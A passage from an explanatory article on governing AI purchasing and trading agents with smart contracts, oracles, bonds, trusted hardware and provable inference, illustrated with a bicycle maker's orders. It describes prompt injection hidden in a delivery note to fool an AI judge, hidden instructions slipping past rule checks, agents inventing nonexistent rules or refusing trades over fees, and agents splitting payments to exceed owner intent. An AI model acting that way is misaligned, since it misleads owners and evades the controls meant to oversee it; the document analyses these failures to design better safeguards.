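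A subtler problem is that a new logic contract may depend on data the old one never stored. Suppose the new code counts how many times the agent has bought each report and refuses a second purchase. The old code never kept that count, and Ethereum treats unstored values as zero. The agent could therefore buy one more copy of every report it already has, unless the upgrade also recorded the past purchases.

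The second agent, which checks the customs paperwork, may hold permissions that came from the purchasing agent. Say the purchasing agent has passed on the right to spend up to 600 dollars on translations and tariff data. If the contract records this as an independent permission, revoking the purchasing agent's access leaves the second agent free to spend. The contract can avoid this by recording who granted each permission and checking the whole chain at every payment. Write *g*(*a*) for the account that granted agent *a*'s permission and *ℓ*(*a*) for the limit in that grant. Then

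$$\text{valid}(a)=\text{granted}(a)\land\text{valid}(g(a)),\qquad \text{limit}(a)=\min\bigl(\ell(a),\,\text{limit}(g(a))\bigr)$$

with the chain ending at the owner, whose authority is always valid. When the manager cuts the purchasing agent's limit to 500 dollars, the second agent's limit drops from 600 to 500 without a separate transaction. Both agents also have to draw on one running total, or they could spend 500 dollars each.

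Revocation then also passes down the chain, which the manager may not want. If the manager revokes the purchasing agent's permission because of a software fault, a customs check that was going well also stops, and the brackets stay at the port until the manager gives the agent running that check its own permission.

### When several companies must agree

So far the bicycle maker has been able to change its own contract as it likes. Changing a workflow that several companies share is harder, because each company may not want the others to reassign the work. Business process researchers studied this problem years before anyone built agents on language models. They usually start with a flowchart in BPMN, a standard notation for the steps of a process and the role responsible for each.

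*A Case Study of Execution of Untrusted Business Process on Permissioned Blockchain* (2019) describes a method and tries it on an order-processing workflow. A blockchain that only approved members can join stores a yes-or-no value for each step that needs action from one of the companies, so they can follow the order's progress. Rules based on the business's requirements control access to the shared data and the transactions. *CATERPILLAR* (2018) describes an engine that runs BPMN flowcharts on Ethereum, but leaves who may perform each task to later work.

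*Dynamic Role Binding in Blockchain-Based Collaborative Business Processes* (López-Pintado, Dumas and colleagues, 2018) extends Caterpillar so that participants can assign roles while a workflow runs. In the paper's main example, a customer orders goods and the supplier nominates a carrier. The nominee must be one of the candidates for the job, and the customer must endorse the choice. Each role starts empty. A nomination fills it once enough of the required parties have voted in favour, and fails once their rejections make the required agreement impossible. A policy can combine endorsements with "and" and "or", so it could require endorsement from the customer and either the supplier or an insurer.

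Removing someone from a role works the same way. If a carrier misses a deadline, the customer can request its release and the supplier can endorse the request. A task waits while its role is empty. The bicycle maker could use this to replace the second agent in the middle of an order, and the customs check would stay on hold until a new agent took over. The policy shouldn't require the second agent's endorsement for its own removal, because the agent could then veto it.

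Policies can also deadlock. Only an account that already holds a role can vote, so if the carrier's appointment needs the customs checker's endorsement and the customs checker's needs the carrier's, neither can ever take up its role. López-Pintado and colleagues translate each policy into a Petri net, a mathematical model of which steps can follow which, and use it to find such deadlocks before anyone publishes the contract.

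The team measured the gas for each operation with up to 40 roles. The table converts these amounts to dollars at 10 gwei per unit of gas and $2,500 per ETH, the prices used earlier for post-conditions.

| Operation | Gas | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy, once for all cases | 154,167–1,803,898 | $3.85–$45.10 |
| Set up role control for one case | 1,340,098 | $33.50 |
| Nominate someone for a role | 111,407–168,270 | $2.79–$4.21 |
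| Vote on a nomination | 76,845–78,184 | $1.92–$1.95 |
| Check the role when someone performs a task | 31,693–33,066 | $0.79–$0.83 |

The experiments covered only nominations, but releases follow the same steps. If they cost the same, replacing a carrier, with one endorsement at each stage, would use about 460,000 gas, or 11.50 dollars. That is trivial for a lorry-load of brackets but would be expensive for an agent that hires a new helper every few minutes. The tests ran on a simulated Ethereum client and measured only cost, not how long real companies would take to vote.

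Changing the steps of a process is harder than changing who performs them. When an engine compiles a flowchart into contract code, a running case must keep the flowchart it started with. *Interpreted Execution of Business Process Models on Blockchain* (2019) criticises compiled engines for this inflexibility and for the cost of deploying so much code, and proposes a general contract that reads the flowchart as stored data. The process can then be changed by changing that data, much as the manager changes the deposit limit. *Controlled flexibility in blockchain-based collaborative business processes*, by López-Pintado, Dumas and two colleagues, later addressed agreed changes during a run. *Blockchain for Business Process Enactment* (2022) reviews it along with many other works in the field.

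These engines only partly suit the purchasing workflow, because they need a flowchart and the purchasing agent makes up its steps as it goes. The companies could still set the few steps that matter most to them in advance, including who approves the carrier and who releases the deposit, and let the agents choose the steps in between.

### AgentCity: rules that agents write

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, go further and let AI agents write many of the rules themselves. They have in mind agents with different owners who work together on the open internet, where no single owner can impose rules on the others. Their design has three tiers of contracts:

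- **Foundational contracts** contain the system's purpose, its hard limits and its register of agents. Only people can change them.
- **Meta-contracts** set the procedures for making rules, doing the work and settling disputes. People write these too, and agents cannot alter them.
- **Operational contracts** divide a job into tasks with budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Agents write these.

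A proposal for an operational contract needs at least five sponsors. The agents debate and rank the proposals. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. An automatic check rejects a winning proposal that breaks the foundational rules, for example by exceeding its budget. An agent called the Codifier then fills in a contract template, and software confirms that every value matches the approved proposal. Other agents bid for the tasks, and ordinary software carries them out within the contract's terms. A panel of people can freeze agents, penalise their owners and amend the foundational rules.

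Since votes do not depend on wealth, a loan like the one used in the Beanstalk attack would not directly buy a majority. An owner could still register many agents, and Ruan and Zhang try to make that expensive by requiring a deposit for each agent.

A monitoring module freezes a task when the agent's behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern. Ruan and Zhang estimate that the blockchain may take up to about six seconds to confirm a change, so the design also has local software that halts the agent at once. By default, three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole job until people review it. An attacker could exploit this by provoking three harmless-looking anomalies, so the design allows agents with better reputations more freezes before the job stops.

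AgentCity locks some foundational settings during a job, so changes to them take effect only when the next job starts. If a job's plan turns out to be faulty, however, the agents can vote on a new one partway through. A new contract then replaces the old one and keeps the results so far. For permissions, the key rule is that each sub-agent inherits its creator's owner, so a penalty always reaches a person. The bicycle maker's second agent would answer to the other firm, which created it, so freezing all of the bicycle maker's agents would not stop it.

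The people who can change foundational settings have a great deal of power. The printed procedure for such a change checks one panel member's signature, possible conflicts of interest and whether the new value is within an allowed range, but it has no timelock. Elsewhere the paper describes a majority vote by a five-person team, and Ruan and Zhang concede that even this concentrates power in a small group.

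They plan two experiments. In the main one, 200 agents share a pool of resources for 200 rounds under four arrangements: no rules, rules in the agents' prompts, contracts without financial incentives, and the full system. Each arrangement gets ten runs, and 15% of the agents are adversarial from the start. At round 100, 15 more adversarial agents join, 20 of the most reputable agents leave, and a finished piece of work fails its audit. The other experiment compares the full system to the arrangement without rules at six population sizes, from 50 to 1,000 agents.

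Ruan and Zhang report no results from either experiment and describe both as "currently in progress". They had completed only small pilot runs with mock contracts written in Python, so their claims about cooperation and safety are predictions. The planned tests will replace the human panel with a fixed decision procedure that never gets tired or distracted, and they expect this to make the system look better than it would with a human panel.

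A bad rule can get through even if every vote is honest. Ruan and Zhang estimate that if an attacker controlled both the Codifier and the service that compiles its contracts, a hidden instruction would have a 50–70% chance of passing all of their checks, including human review. They call that risk unacceptable for critical infrastructure.

They also acknowledge that the agents overseeing the rule-making are language models with known biases. If those agents misjudge another agent's reputation, the error can end up in the contract. The software will then enforce it, which Ruan and Zhang say amplifies the bias. The software will also enforce mistakes in rules that people write, since "constitutional enforcement is neutral regarding the content of the constitution". A contract that wrongly excluded an honest supplier would reject its bids as reliably as the bicycle maker's contract rejects payments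 to a stranger.

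## How does a contract learn what an agent did off the blockchain?

A contract can penalise a supplier fairly only if it has evidence of what the supplier did. Suppose the bicycle maker changes its terms so that the contract holds the 800 dollars until the 2,000 brackets arrive. The purchasing agent has placed the order, and a lorry has left the supplier's yard. The contract must now release the money or return it, depending on whether the supplier delivered the brackets.

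An oracle has to report "delivered" or "not delivered", and the contract can check who sent the report but not whether it is true. In Allen and colleagues' example of this oracle problem, an oracle can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that it is raining there.

### Signed reports

The simplest evidence is a signed report. When the carrier's driver scans the pallet, the carrier's software signs a message with the order number, the quantity and the time. The contract checks the signature against the carrier's stored address and pays the supplier. A gateway could sign records of the agent's emails and database entries in the same way.

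The signature proves that someone with the carrier's key signed exactly that message. The bicycle maker still has to trust that the driver scanned the right pallet, that nobody stole the key, and that the boxes contain brackets.

Choosing the right signer matters more than the cryptography. A supplier's report of its own delivery is nearly worthless as evidence. In *FlashProve-Next*, a design for checking the responses of commercial language models, Song (2026) objects to signed receipts from AI providers for the same reason, that they come from the party the customer suspects. The bicycle maker's warehouse is best placed to see what arrived, but the company could deny the delivery and keep both the brackets and the money. The carrier has less reason to lie, although the supplier may be paying it.

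Many carriers publish a tracking page instead of signing anything. The encryption that protects a web connection can't prove to others what the page said, because the website and its visitor share the same secret key. Allen and colleagues explain that the visitor could therefore forge a page without anyone else being able to tell. Some oracles solve this by hiding the key from the visitor. Town Crier makes the connection inside a trusted execution environment. Others use a cryptographic protocol between two parties, or route the connection through the oracle. Such an oracle can prove a single statement, such as "the carrier's site lists this order as delivered", without putting the price or the delivery address on a public blockchain.

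### Networks of reporters

A single reporter can lie or break down, so oracle networks use a committee. Its members fetch the answer independently, and software combines their reports and discards outliers. Allen and colleagues give one-third as a typical limit on the share of dishonest members a committee can tolerate, which is three in a committee of ten.

If each of the ten reporters has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that four or more are corrupt is about one in a thousand. But the reporters' errors may not be independent. If all ten read the same tracking page, and it shows a delivery when the driver has left the brackets at the wrong factory, all ten will honestly report a delivery and the contract will pay. If that page is wrong for 2% of orders, an honest committee that relies on it will also be wrong for 2%, however many members it has. Adding a different kind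 of source, such as a weighbridge at the bicycle maker's gate, would help more than adding an eleventh reporter.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment lets the contract rely on a program instead of the person running it. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. An oracle operator could use such an environment to run a program that reads the tracking page and reports the result. If the hardware works as intended, the operator cannot change the program without the attestation changing too.

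The program can be a language model that reads delivery notes. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's version slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

The bicycle maker now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Server chip makers gave up some resistance to physical attack in order to protect very large memories quickly. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.Fail, an attack that exploited one such compromise by intercepting traffic between the processor and its memory.

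Physical attacks have since become cheaper and harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts that an attacker can install in one brief visit. Earlier devices for this type of memory were bulky and slowed the computer down, but this one runs at full speed. It makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypt correctly. On servers with Intel's TDX protection, the team used the device to forge attestations, which let a program of the attacker's choice pass as the trusted one.

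Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, that lets whoever controls the host computer read and modify protected memory or forge attestations. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently redirect a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

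How much these findings matter depends on who runs the machine. If the supplier's business partner keeps the oracle in its own server room, an attestation is weak evidence of delivery. Few people would tamper with a server to steal 800 dollars, but one oracle may serve thousands of contracts, which makes it a more valuable target. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that combines the attestation with evidence that the machine is in a secured data centre, though the bicycle maker then has to trust the data centre's staff.

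### Proving which model answered

A contract's terms might name a particular language model to read the delivery note and tracking record and decide whether the supplier delivered. The model's operator could run a cheaper model to save money, or make up the answer. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out without trusted hardware.

The operator first publishes a commitment *c*, a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights θ, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. It then runs the model on the evidence *x*, gets the answer *y*, and computes a proof that

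$$\exists\,\theta:\quad \mathrm{Com}(\theta)=c\;\land\; y=f_\theta(x)$$

In words, the committed model gives this answer to this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The cost of such proofs fell sharply in 2026. In August, Allen and colleagues still called it prohibitive and cited a benchmark in which networks with about 18 million parameters took around a minute to prove. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works with a 400-billion-parameter model. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents.

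The table compares them with an older system, zkLLM, and with a faster method from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In the faster method, the operator commits to the whole computation but reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. The method is therefore better at catching an operator who cheats repeatedly than at settling one disputed order. The FlashProve figures are from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

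| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, at 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | About 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 seconds | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds |
| Random paths | Llama-2-7B | About 6 milliseconds | About 3.4 MB | About 12 milliseconds |

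Generating a proof still takes far more computation than running the model. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they prove. The expense is serious for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but a few cents adds little to an 800-dollar payment.

Proof size is a bigger obstacle for a contract. The FlashProve and Sable proofs are far too big for an Ethereum transaction, so someone has to check them elsewhere and send the contract a signed report that they are valid. This report is better than the carrier's because anyone with the proof can repeat the check. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs by proving that the checking was done correctly, but has built only parts of that system. Sable's current proofs also reveal some information about the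 computation, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Exactly what is proved also matters when money depends on one word. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model would most likely produce after the supplied text. That could be enough for a verdict of "yes" or "no", but if the model reasons first, the default proof doesn't show that the model wrote the reasoning. Solberg also notes that a reply cut short passes FlashProve's check as a shorter reply, so an operator could cut "Delivered, but 400 brackets are missing" to "Delivered". Sable checks every token and whether the reply ended where it should.

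Song's system checks a random sample of the computation, which lets a provider keep its usual software. At the default settings, a provider that changes just under half the tokens in every reply still passes. Song chose these settings to catch providers that substitute cheaper models, and they would probably do that well, but they would not reliably catch an operator who deletes "not" from a twenty-word verdict.

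A valid proof of which model ran does not show that the model's answer was right. The supplier may have forged the delivery note, or the model may have misread it. In either case, the proof would still be valid and the contract would pay for brackets that never arrived. Song explicitly states that the system does not guarantee the truth of information from outside tools.

A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that calculate the same correct stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old patient. One follows the scoring rules. The other confuses the patient's age with other numbers, skips a rule and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test, but its errors happen not to change the total. A model might likewise answer "delivered" correctly because the supplier's email sounded confident, and then give the same wrong answer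 when another supplier lies with equal confidence.

### Claims that stand unless challenged

An optimistic scheme requires proof only if someone objects. The supplier puts up collateral and claims that it has delivered. The contract pays if nobody disputes the claim within a fixed challenge period. To dispute it, the bicycle maker must also put up collateral, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits theirs.

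When the dispute is about a computation, the contract can settle it without repeating all the work. Allen and colleagues describe the procedure. Each side has committed to the state of the computer's memory after every step. The contract asks both for the state at the halfway point. If the two match, the disagreement is in the later half of the computation, and if they differ, it is in the earlier half. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, which it runs itself. For a computation of *N* steps this takes

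$$k=\lceil \log_2 N\rceil$$

rounds, or about 40 for a trillion steps.

Arbitrum and Optimism, layer-2 networks like Base, use schemes of this type, with challenge periods that have typically lasted about a week. The method is harder to use with language models because different chips may round numbers in a different order, so two honest parties can get slightly different results. TAO, one system that Allen and colleagues review, accepts results within a tolerance measured for each type of operation. Another, Verde, makes every machine calculate in the same order.

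The contract can't settle a dispute over a missing lorry-load of brackets by running a step again, so someone has to judge the evidence. UMA, an optimistic oracle, sends disputed claims to a vote of its token holders. Many of its undisputed claims become final after two hours. That would be too short for the bicycle maker, because a supplier could claim delivery on Friday evening and have the money before the warehouse opened on Monday. A week would give the warehouse time to count the brackets, but an honest supplier would have to wait that long to be paid.

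These schemes also depend on someone checking the claims. Suppose it costs an outsider 5 dollars to investigate a claim, and exposing a false one earns 200 dollars. Checking pays only if more than one claim in 40 is false, so outsiders have less reason to check as false claims become rarer. The bicycle maker is the obvious party to check deliveries because it can look in its own warehouse, but it also benefits most from a false complaint.

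### How large a deposit deters cheating?

A contract can't force the supplier to send the brackets, but it can make failing to send them expensive. One way is to hold the 800 dollars in escrow. The contract can also require a bond, which is a deposit of the supplier's own money that the supplier loses if it cheats. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes such bonds for AI agents that take on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to an insurance pool or to whoever suffered the harm.

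Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and *D* the size of the bond. A cheat who keeps the gain even when caught loses money on average only if

$$pD>G$$

Suppose the bicycle maker pays the 800 dollars in advance, and a supplier that sends nothing has a 25% chance of losing its bond. The bond must then exceed 3,200 dollars. A bond of 1,000 dollars is too small, even though it exceeds the payment, because the expected penalty is only 250 dollars.

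Escrow reduces the bond needed, because a supplier that is caught never receives the money. The condition becomes

$$pD>(1-p)G$$

and the bond must exceed 2,400 dollars. Better detection reduces it much further. If the oracle catches 80% of false claims, anything above 200 dollars is enough.

Escrow would not stop the second agent from copying the customer list. If its firm can sell the list for $500 and has a 10% chance of being caught, only a bond above $5,000 would deter it, and few firms would lock up that much for a routine customs check.

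The calculation assumes that the supplier cares only about average profit. An established firm also has a reputation to lose, so a smaller bond might be enough, but a firm about to go bankrupt might cheat however large the bond is. The contract also has to stop a supplier from pledging the same bond for several orders. Otherwise, a supplier could secure ten 800-dollar payments with one 2,400-dollar bond, cheat on all ten, and lose the bond only once.

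### An AI judge as the oracle

A delivery is easier to check than much of the work agents might do for each other, such as a report on a supplier's finances. *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that an ordinary contract cannot assess work like this, and suggests using an AI judge as the contract's oracle. The judge would receive the finished work and the contract's terms, then return "pass" or "fail". A "fail" would block the payment and alert whoever oversees the agents. The paper reports no test of the idea. A footnote adds that the judges would need strict performance assessments, independent providers and protection against manipulation.

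Manipulation is a serious danger because the parties to a dispute supply much of the evidence. The supplier could hide a prompt injection in its delivery note, and the contract would release the money if the injection worked. If the contract specifies a public model so that everyone can verify its answers, the supplier can test different wordings on a copy of the model until one works.

AI judges also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Huang and colleagues list several known biases, including a preference for longer answers, answers in a certain position, and text from the judge's own family of models. A supplier that submits a ten-page account of the delivery might therefore have an advantage over a warehouse manager who writes only that nothing arrived.

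Their own system, TRUST, breaks an AI's reasoning into parts and has software, language models and people check them. Votes count in proportion to the money each auditor has at stake. TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy, 4–18% above the alternatives tested, and remained resilient when a fifth of the auditors were corrupt. This improves on a single judge, but more than a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

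Wrong verdicts hurt honest suppliers too. Let *q* be the chance that the judge fails a genuine delivery. An honest supplier then loses both its payment and its bond with probability *q*, so its average loss per order is

$$q(G+D)$$

Suppose a judge were right about 72.4% of deliveries, whether genuine or false. That is TRUST's figure for auditing reasoning, and a judge of deliveries could do better or worse. With the 800 dollars in escrow, a bond of about 305 dollars would deter false claims. But honest suppliers would also lose an average of about 305 dollars per order to wrong rulings, so they would raise their prices or sell to somebody else. If the judge were right 99% of the time, the bond and the average loss would each fall to about 8 dollars.

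These figures assume that the supplier cannot influence the judge. If hidden text led the judge to accept a false claim nine times out of ten, the bond would have to exceed 7,200 dollars.

The bicycle maker could let the loser appeal to people, but disputed decisions at UMA suggest that people are not always better. The betting site Polymarket has used UMA to settle its markets. In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a market of about 7 million dollars by deciding that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, more than a month before the two countries signed one. One large token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. That July, in a market with more than 200 million dollars in trades, the voters decided that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had not worn a suit, although several news outlets had described his outfit at a NATO summit as one.

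An AI judge with no money at stake might have avoided the error over the minerals deal. But it would have had as much trouble with the dispute over the suit, which was largely about what counts as one. "Delivered" can also be unclear, because the supplier might send 1,960 brackets, or 2,000 with the holes in the wrong place.

The bicycle maker can leave the judge less to decide by writing a more precise test, such as "at least 1,980 brackets that fit the sample, counted at our warehouse within three days". It can also split the payment. If the contract releases 400 dollars on the carrier's signature and the other 400 after the count, a mistake at either stage puts only half the money at risk.

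## Does an agent that keeps to the contract do what its owner wanted?

Suppose the brackets arrive, the warehouse counts 2,000 of them, and the contract pays the supplier. The purchasing agent has followed every rule, yet it has paid a fifth more than another supplier on the allowlist was asking, and the brackets are made of a steel that will rust after one winter on salted roads. The bicycle maker wanted a fair price from a suitable supplier, but the contract could check only the amount, the recipient and the time.

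A programmer can approximate "a fair price" with a rule in the contract, such as one that requires three recorded quotes and rejects any order priced more than 10% above the lowest. But an agent could satisfy that rule without looking for a good price, by getting two of the quotes from firms that always charge too much. The rule would also block a supplier whose better steel costs 15% more.

### Why no written rule covers every case

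Economists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades in agreements between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. A complete contract would set out what follows from every action in every circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. The paper gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the promise doesn't state these exceptions.

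People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting more terms costs more than it seems worth, or because no court could verify a term at reasonable cost. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide once they have more information. All of this applies to smart contracts, and verification is harder for them because they have only the data on their chain, while a judge can listen to witnesses.

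Agreements between people work because law and custom fill the gaps in them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The person walks around it, because they expect that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A smart contract, like the robot, follows only what has been specified. If the code for the pea sale has no hurricane clause, the farmer loses the bond when a hurricane prevents delivery, whatever both sides had assumed.

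Unlike the contract, the language model behind an agent has learned a great deal about custom from text, so the purchasing agent may well avoid rust-prone steel without a rule against it. But it isn't guaranteed to, and the contract cannot detect whether it did.

More precise rules can also make results worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research on jobs where only part of the work is easy to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid per repair may recommend repairs that nobody needs. A delivery test such as "at least 1,980 brackets that fit the sample" has the same weakness, because it gives the supplier a reason to save money on the steel. One remedy is to tie less of the payment to the measurable part. The bicycle maker could withhold part of the price until an engineer has used the brackets for a month, but then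 the payment depends on the engineer's judgement again.

### 3,505 trading agents with real money

A 21-day market called DX Terminal Pro gives an idea of how much of an agent's behaviour lies outside its contract. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report that 3,505 agents using their users' money carried out about 300,000 on-chain actions and traded about $20 million. The researchers belong to DX Research Group (DXRG), which built and ran the market, and their figures come partly from its internal logs, though anyone can inspect the trades on the blockchain. In a press release during the event, DXRG said nobody knew whether it would work at all.

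Each user put ETH into a vault, a contract that held the funds their agent traded with. Users could write instructions, set five sliders for things like risk and trade size, withdraw unspent ETH or pause the agent, but they could not pick trades. The agents chose among 12 memecoins, tokens whose value rests mostly on their popularity, and each trade cost 2.3% in fees. All the agents used the same language model, a version of Qwen3. Every few minutes the software sent the model a new prompt, and it had to respond with one tool call to buy, sell or observe.

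Three layers shaped what an agent did.

| Layer | What it controlled | What happened if the model ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Vault contract | The agent's software could swap tokens but could not withdraw money, change settings or call other contracts | The contract refused the call |
| Policy checks on a server | Permitted tokens, balances, position limits, well-formed requests | The server did not submit the trade |
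| Prompt | How often to trade, how much risk to take, how long to hold a token | The trade could still go through |

The vault's rules let a confused agent swap its owner's ETH for a token that was about to collapse, but not send the ETH to a stranger. It is less clear whether the contract itself enforced the caps on trade size and slippage (the difference between the expected and actual price). The vault's documentation lists both settings, but Barton and colleagues call them backend constraints. If only the server checked them, whoever controlled the server could have bypassed them.

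Some rules in the prompt could have gone into the contract. For example, an agent was supposed to wait about 40 minutes after selling a token before buying it again, and a contract can check that if it stores the time of each sale. But the prompt made an exception for certain high-priority instructions from the owner, and a contract can't determine whether an instruction like "get back in if it recovers" applies yet.

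Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid trades settled, counting only trades that passed the policy checks and that the server then submitted. If the checks had rejected 300 of 1,000 proposed trades and 699 of the other 700 had settled, the rate would still be 99.9%. The rate is good evidence that the software built transactions correctly, but no evidence that the trades were wise or that the owners wanted them.

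### Mistakes that look like ordinary trades

Before the launch, the team spent about three weeks testing and revising the prompt. In 57% of decisions to sell, the model's reasoning cited a nonexistent rule, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The share fell to 3% after the team removed wording that sounded like law, told the model not to treat its past decisions as precedents, and forbade invented rules.

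Other agents did too little. In 32.5% of observations, fees deterred the agent from trading. Some caution made sense, since buying a token and selling it again cost about 4.5%, but these tokens' prices typically moved by 10–50% in a day. When the team moved one sentence about the fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of reasoning samples that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. Placing the fee next to the typical price moves brought inaction due to fees below 10%.

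The agents also misunderstood the market they were trading in. The market regularly eliminated its smallest token and compensated the holders. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination, holding it could have paid better than selling, but the prompt emphasised the crash and the agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours. After the team rewrote the prompt to explain the payout first, the share of capital in use rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test group. In another version, the agents treated the team's loose numerical guidance as targets, and those on the most active setting traded less often than those on the middle one.

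No vault contract would have caught these problems. An agent that sells because of an invented rule sends the same transaction as one that sells for a good reason, and an agent that gives fees too much weight sends no transaction. The team fixed the problems by rewording the prompt and changing the contents of the model's memory.

The improvement from 57% to 3% is a little uncertain. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified samples of the agents' written reasoning, and the reasons a model writes are not always why it acts. In a separate experiment, the same group swapped the names of tokens and found that models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited market data. The new prompt clearly removed most invented rules from the agents' explanations, but it may have changed their decisions less.

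The team did not change the prompt during the live event. Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Barton and colleagues point out that they did not assign the instructions at random, and people who can write a good exit rule may know more about trading. The most successful active group was the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat, and only 41% of them ended in profit.

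### Permitted payments, unwanted totals

On the third day of the event, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. The agents did not communicate, but they all received the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Every purchase could follow its own vault's rules and still add to a rush that none of those rules covered.

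One owner's payments can also each comply with the contract but together produce a result the owner didn't want. Suppose the purchasing agent pays Supplier A an 800-dollar deposit for 2,000 brackets, then receives an email about delays and pays Supplier B the same deposit for another 2,000. Each deposit is under the limit, goes to a supplier on the allowlist and has its own order number, but the bicycle maker now has 4,000 brackets on the way.

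According to *SoK*, the survey of blockchain payments between agents, an agent can exceed what its owner intended by repeating, splitting or cleverly timing payments, and several agents can do so by dividing the payments among themselves. The owner also gives permission in advance, and no later payment requires anyone to check whether it still serves the original purpose.

Commercial wallets have drawn the same criticism. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes wallets for agents from the internet company Cloudflare, with an allowance, an allowlist and a maximum payment. When they were announced, customers could only reserve a name, and payments were to follow. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* calls the three controls "a budget rather than a policy" because none of them relates one payment to another. That is slightly too strong, since an allowance does depend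 on earlier payments, though only on their sum. The article lists three rules that need more than a sum, and the table shows what a contract would need to enforce them.

| Rule | What the contract would have to store | What it still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only vendors that the agent has already checked against an approved catalogue | A record of each check | Whether the check was careful |
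| Never pay two vendors for the same thing within an hour | The time of each payment and a label for what it bought | Whether "brackets" and "steel fixings" are the same thing |
| Get approval before the first purchase from a new merchant | Every merchant paid so far and a signed approval | Whether the person who signed had looked at the merchant |

The ban on paying two vendors for the same thing would have stopped the deposit to Supplier B only if the agent had given both orders the same label and placed them within an hour of each other.

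InfoQ also warns about agents making payments in parallel. If a server checks five payments against an allowance before it subtracts any of them, all five may pass even though together they exceed it. Two bundled payments can exceed a smart account's daily limit in the same way, and the same fix works for servers and contracts.

### The risk that a counter cannot remove

A contract may hold a complete record of past payments but no record of what the owner wants now. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The owner approves the original recipients and one substitute for each, and allows at most one substitution. Later the owner decides to use the substitute for the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify this decision. An attacker has taken over the agent, which holds valid permissions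 for all eight possible payments.

A cap on the total value of substitutions must be at least 12 units, or the owner could not replace the recipient of the largest payment. The attacker can then pay 12 units to the old recipient and send all three 4-unit payments to substitutes, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the contract instead limits the number of substitutions to one, the attacker can misdirect 16 units by paying 12 to the old recipient and 4 to an unwanted substitute.

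No rule can do better without blocking something that the owner approved. Replacing the recipient of one 4-unit payment and leaving the other three alone is also an approved plan, and the contract has no evidence that it is the wrong one. More generally, suppose the owner allows up to *q* substitutions that change only the recipient. If the contract has to let every approved plan through and cannot tell which is current, the smallest possible worst-case loss is

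$$D_q=\sum_{i=1}^{\min(2q,\,n)} w_i, \qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n$$

where the *w*ᵢ are the *n* payments from largest to smallest. In words, an attacker can always misdirect an amount equal to the 2*q* largest payments. In the example, *q* is 1 and the two largest payments add up to 16.

In Zheng and colleagues' comparisons on larger sets of payments, counting substitutions reduced the worst-case loss by about 3% to 17% compared with capping their value. A contract that waits until it can verify the owner's decision reduces the loss to zero but pays some suppliers late.

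### What the remedies cost

A cumulative budget is the simplest remedy. The contract stores only one running total, and the owner doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. But a budget limits how much the agent spends, not what it spends it on, so an attacker who stays just under the limit can take nearly all of it, as happened with the exchange that skimmed a little from every swap.

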